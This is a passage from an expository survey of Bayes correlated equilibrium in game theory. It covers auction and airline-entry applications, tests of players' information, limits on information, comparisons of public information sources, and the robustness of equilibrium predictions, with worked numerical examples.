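The bidders' information can vary from one auction to the next. Each auction produces a BCE outcome for the same minimum signals, and any mixture of BCE is also a BCE, so the researcher can still pool the bids. The researcher can also use a single linear program to impose obedience in both the old auction and a proposed new one, and find the highest and lowest revenue that the new one could bring.

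Tamer and colleagues apply the method to bids for offshore oil tracts in the United States. They estimate a set of possible value distributions, with a confidence region that accounts for the limited number of auctions. They don't test a null hypothesis about what the bidders knew.

### Firms that enter and leave

Avoiding assumptions about what decision-makers know is harder when today's choice affects tomorrow's options. Suppose that being active in a market earns a firm 1 or −1 each period with equal probability, that entering costs c and leaving is free, and that the firm discounts the next period by 10 per cent. If it never learns its profit in advance, it expects to earn nothing and won't enter at any positive cost. If it sees each period's profit before deciding, it enters in a good period when 1 − c + 0.45c ≥ 0, or when c is below about 1.82. The 0.45c is the expected discounted saving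 from already being in the market if the next period is good too. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the firm was uninformed would conclude from any entry that entry was free.

Standard models of such markets assume that each firm knows the shocks to its own profits and nothing about its rivals' shocks. Koh treats this as a minimum and lets firms know more. The resulting *Markov correlated equilibrium* is a BCE for games that go on indefinitely, with a mediator whose recommendations depend only on the current period's circumstances. Koh proves that its outcomes are exactly those of *Markov perfect equilibria* when players may have extra signals. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players' strategies also depend only on the current period's circumstances.

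The proof holds future play fixed and adds its discounted value to today's payoffs. This leaves a single-period game, to which Bergemann and Morris's theorem applies. This step requires the hidden shocks to be independent across periods, given what everyone can see, so that today's signals contain nothing useful for tomorrow. Koh demonstrates the method on numerical examples rather than real market data, and doesn't test a hypothesis about information.

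### Testing what players know

Han and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the players have at least the information in a structure chosen by the researcher. If the hypothesis is true, the observed choices must lie in that structure's BCE set, apart from sampling error.

Two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns ε if it enters alone and ε − Δ if its rival enters too, where Δ is between 0 and 1. Each firm's ε is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. If both firms know both draws, firm 1 enters alone whenever its own ε is positive and its rival's is negative. Such draws occur a quarter of the time, and no further information can change what the firms do then. If instead each firm knows only its own ε and Δ is 0.5, each enters when its ε is above 0.2. Each therefore enters 40 per cent of the time, and firm 1 enters alone with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.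 This is below a quarter, so a researcher with enough data could reject complete information without knowing Δ.

The general test uses the fact that BCE sets are convex. If the observed frequencies lie outside the set, some weighted sum of them is higher than it could be in any BCE. Han and colleagues find the weights for which the excess is largest relative to its standard error, then resample the data many times to see how large an excess chance alone would produce. Because the payoffs are unknown, they repeat the comparison for every parameter value they allow and reject the null hypothesis only if the excess is too large for all of them.

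Their application is to American air travel. Economists know that an airline has lower costs and higher demand on routes from its hubs, but not whether it is also better informed there. The data cover 1,810 routes with a hub at one end or both, in the first quarter of 2019. On each route there are three players:

| Player | Share of routes it serves |
|---|---|
| Major airline with a hub on the route | 42.5% |
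| Other major airlines | 15.2% |
| Low-cost and other carriers | 79.8% |

The null hypothesis is that the hub airline knows all three players' profit shocks, while the others know at least their own. Han and colleagues divide the routes into 16 types by the size of the market and by how strong a presence each player has at the airports. At the 5 per cent level, corrected for making 16 comparisons, they reject the hypothesis for seven types. Six of these are among the eight types with large markets. The seventh is the type with small markets where all three players have a strong presence. (The paper's introduction gives two rejections under the stricter of its two corrections, but its table of results shows seven under both.)

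A hub airline might still know more than its rivals. Under the hypothesis, it observes their profit shocks exactly, so even a very good estimate would violate the hypothesis. In simulations, however, the test rarely detects such small departures, because a BCE set also contains the behaviour of players with slightly less information. The rejections therefore suggest that hub airlines are far from observing the shocks exactly. The rejections could also result from an error in the profit model, which treats each route separately although airlines plan whole networks.

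A failure to reject would have been ambiguous, because the hypothesis that the hub has special knowledge also holds if every airline knows everything. For such cases, Han and colleagues propose testing complete information first, and testing the hub's special knowledge only after rejecting complete information. Each test can use the full 5 per cent level. If complete information is true, the weaker hypothesis is true too, and the researcher can wrongly reject it only after wrongly rejecting complete information.

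### An upper limit on information

Minimum signals set the least that players can know. Brooks and colleagues also limit how much players can know, by allowing only information structures in a set chosen by the analyst. An outcome is *feasible* if the players could produce it with an allowed structure, whether or not they would want to. For some sets, discarding the BCE that are not feasible does not leave exactly the possible equilibrium outcomes.

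Suppose the set contains only the consultant who is right 80 per cent of the time. The clerk's faulty copy of the verdict is right 65 per cent of the time, which is just enough for the firm to invest after a favourable copy, since 0.65 × 0.55 − 0.35 is slightly above zero. Investing according to the copy is therefore obedient, and it is feasible because a firm with the original verdict could add the same errors. But no firm with the original would add them. If the analyst also includes the clerk's copy in the set, the outcome becomes an equilibrium.

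The missing condition is *individual garbling completeness*. A set of allowed structures has this property if, whenever each player independently adds noise to their own signal in one of them, the players can faithfully reproduce the resulting structure from some structure in the set. "Faithfully" means that they can add noise to their signals without wanting to look at the original signals. Brooks and colleagues prove that a set has this property if and only if, in every game, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that are both feasible and obedient.

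One direction of the proof treats a feasible and obedient outcome as an information structure whose signals are recommended actions. Because the outcome is feasible, players can generate these recommendations by adding noise to the signals of an allowed structure. Completeness then ensures that they can faithfully reproduce the recommendations from some allowed structure, so each player is willing to follow their recommendation. To prove the other direction, Brooks and colleagues follow Gossner in constructing a game in which players report their signals.

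A convenient limit of this kind measures how far the players' actions depend on the state:

Σ |Pr(a, θ) − Pr(a) ψ(θ)| ≤ κ,

where the sum runs over all action profiles and states. If κ is zero, the actions must be independent of the state. Adding noise can't increase the sum, so the condition for completeness holds. The limit also keeps the problem linear. In the investment game, the sum equals the difference between the probabilities of investing in the good and the bad state. The government's best plan has a difference of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If κ is half of that, the highest total probability of investment also halves, from 0.775 to 0.3875.

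Brooks and colleagues apply the limit to a coordinated attack. Two players each choose an action aᵢ of 0, 1/2 or 1, for no attack, a half attack or a full attack. Player i's payoff is aᵢ(θ − aⱼ/2 − 1/4), where aⱼ is the other player's action and θ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. With unlimited information, both players can attack fully whenever θ is 1 and one-seventh of the time when it is −1. They can instead both make half attacks whenever θ is 1 and one-third of the time when it is −1. The share is higher for half attacks because a player loses less when the other attacks less.

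| Both players choose | Highest probability | κ required | Probability per unit of κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full attack | 4/7 | 6/7 | 2/3 |
| A half attack | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Suppose a designer values a joint half attack at 80 per cent of a full one. Without a limit on information, the full attack is better, yielding 0.571 against 0.533 for the half attack. If κ is 0.3, the half attack is better, yielding 0.24 against 0.2. When information is scarce, the designer does better with actions that require less information to justify.

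In games where payoffs are linear in the state, limiting the players' information has the same effect on the worst case as leaving it unlimited and replacing the prior with a less spread-out one. In a first-price auction with a common value, for instance, the worst information still consists of independent signals, but the highest signal now reveals only an estimate of the value.

The limit applies to what the players know jointly. A κ of zero therefore rules out the coin-toss rule in the matching game, even though neither player alone learns anything about the state from that rule. Brooks and colleagues conjecture that their results still hold when an analyst combines the limit with minimum signals for each player. They sketch the argument but don't prove it.

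### Comparing sources that choose what to announce

The expansion order compares fixed sets of signals, but a weather service or a rating agency can decide how much to publish, and its audience already knows something. Lagziel and colleagues ask when one such source, which they call an *oracle*, can replace another. An oracle can tell some states apart and may make any public announcement based on that information. The players' private information stays fixed. One oracle *dominates* another if, for every game and every announcement rule the other might use, it has a rule that leads to the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Lagziel and colleagues don't count a larger set as an improvement, because an oracle can't choose the equilibrium and the additional equilibria may be bad.

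In their example, two rock bands each decide whether to play in a city today or tomorrow, and a storm will hit on one of the two days. There are four equally likely states. The storm comes today in A and C and tomorrow in B and D. The bands and two forecasters can't tell apart the states that the table groups together:

| | States |
|---|---|
| Band 1 | {A, D}, {B, C} |
| Band 2 | {A}, {B}, {C, D} |
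| Forecaster 1 | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |
| Forecaster 2 | {A, C}, {B, D} |

If the forecasters can't randomize, forecaster 2 can only announce the day of the storm or say nothing. After an announcement, both bands play on the dry day, split the audience and earn $1 million each. Forecaster 1 can produce the same outcome by announcing everything it knows, which is enough for both bands to work out the day of the storm. But it can also announce only whether the state is in {A, B} or {C, D}. Band 1 then knows the day of the storm, while band 2 still can't tell C from D. In one equilibrium, band 2 picks a day at random in those two states. The bands then often play on different days, and on average band 1 earns $1.8 million and band 2 $450,000, more in total than when both know the day of the storm.

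Lagziel and colleagues prove that, without randomization, one oracle dominates another exactly when, for any announcement by the other, it can leave every player knowing what they would know after that announcement. By this standard, forecaster 1 dominates forecaster 2 but not vice versa.

The answer changes when forecaster 2 randomizes. Suppose it predicts a storm today with probability 0.8 if one is coming today and 0.2 if not. To copy this prediction, forecaster 1 needs a message that is four times as likely in A as in D, and four times as likely in C as in either B or D. Forecaster 1 can't tell A from B, so the message must be equally likely in those two states. But that makes it 16 times as likely in C as in D, rather than four, so no copy is possible.

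If the players have no common knowledge that narrows down the state, an oracle that may randomize dominates another only if it can tell apart every pair of states that the other can. Neither forecaster meets this condition. A companion paper covers the remaining cases.

### When are two information structures close?

The order doesn't distinguish expansions that add very little from those that change a great deal. In the e-mail game, choosing α gives a positive payoff only if the state is good and the other player also chooses α. Consider a version in which a message is lost only 1 per cent of the time, player 1 sends a single message in the good state, and player 2 doesn't reply. This version has an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses α in the good state and player 2 chooses α after receiving the message. Player 1's expected payoff from α in the good state is 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.01 × 0.6 =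 0.39, compared with zero from β.

Adding automatic confirmations, each with the same risk of loss, expands this structure and destroys the equilibrium. If player 1 receives no confirmation, player 1 now believes that the original message was lost with probability 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or just over one-half. Choosing α is then too risky, and the same reasoning applies at each later step of the exchange, as before.

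Bergemann and colleagues make this difference precise with a distance between information structures. Two structures are within ε of each other if, under each, with probability at least 1 − ε, the players have common (1 − ε)-belief that their beliefs, including those about one another, are within ε of beliefs that occur in both structures. By this measure, the single message approaches common knowledge of the state as the risk of loss shrinks. The exchange with confirmations never does, because the player waiting for a reply always thinks there is about an even chance that their last message was lost.

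They prove that this is the weakest notion of closeness that guarantees close equilibrium outcomes in every game, if players may fall slightly short of their best payoff. To show that closeness is enough, they take the decision rule for one structure and apply it to the other wherever the similarity is approximate common knowledge. Players there lose little by following the rule, since they are nearly certain that the others' beliefs are similar too.

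If two structures are not close, one can build a game that has different outcomes under them. Players report their beliefs and also choose between two actions. One action is dominant for players whose beliefs can occur under only one of the structures. Other players copy it if they think it even slightly likely that their opponent will choose it, so the action spreads, as in the e-mail game. With one player there is nobody to copy, and two structures are close whenever their distributions of posteriors are close.

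### Predictions that survive small errors

This notion of closeness is strict because it must preserve every equilibrium outcome in every game. Morris and Ui allow a wider range of errors and ask which predictions for a given game still hold under them. They assume the analyst has each player's beliefs approximately right but doesn't know whether the players also see signals that correlate their actions without changing their beliefs. A belief-invariant BCE is *robust* if every game sufficiently near the analyst's model has a belief-invariant BCE close to the original one.

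No ordinary equilibrium of the matching game passes this test. To show this, Morris and Ui add a third state in which player 1 always prefers α and player 2 wants to choose differently from player 1. The state depends on a random number n, which is 0 with a small probability, and each later number is slightly less likely than the one before. The new state occurs if n is 0, the state that rewards matching if n is odd, and the state that rewards mismatching if n is even and positive. Player 1 can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and player 2 can't tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3.

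Player 1 chooses α when n is 0. When player 2 can't tell 0 from 1, the lower number is slightly more likely, so player 2 chooses β. Player 1, unsure between 1 and 2, thinks it slightly more likely that the state rewards matching and that player 2 is choosing β, and so chooses β too. Continuing in this way fixes every choice:

| n | What the state rewards | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching | β | β |
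| 2 | Mismatching | β | α |
| 3 | Matching | α | α |
| 4 | Mismatching | α | β |

The pattern then repeats. As the new state becomes rarer, the players' beliefs about the state approach fifty-fifty and their play approaches the coin-toss rule. Under the stricter measure of distance, this game is not close to the original, because a player who is unsure between 1 and 2 thinks there is a probability of about one-half that the opponent considers the new state reasonably likely.

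Morris and Ui's main result applies to games that have a potential. In such a game, the set of belief-invariant BCE that maximise the potential's expected value is robust, meaning that every nearby game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. In the matching game, the potential is the players' shared payoff, and only the coin-toss rule raises its expected value to 1. The result gives a sufficient condition for robustness. Many games have no potential, but Morris and Ui extend the result to some of them with a more general function.

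When players have more reason to take a high action if others do, an ordinary equilibrium is robust if it alone maximises the potential. For the two firms with complementary investments, joint investment maximises the potential when both believe that the good state has a probability above 0.613, the same threshold as for a designer who expects the worst equilibrium. An analyst who worries about small errors in the model should therefore predict investment above that threshold and no investment below it.
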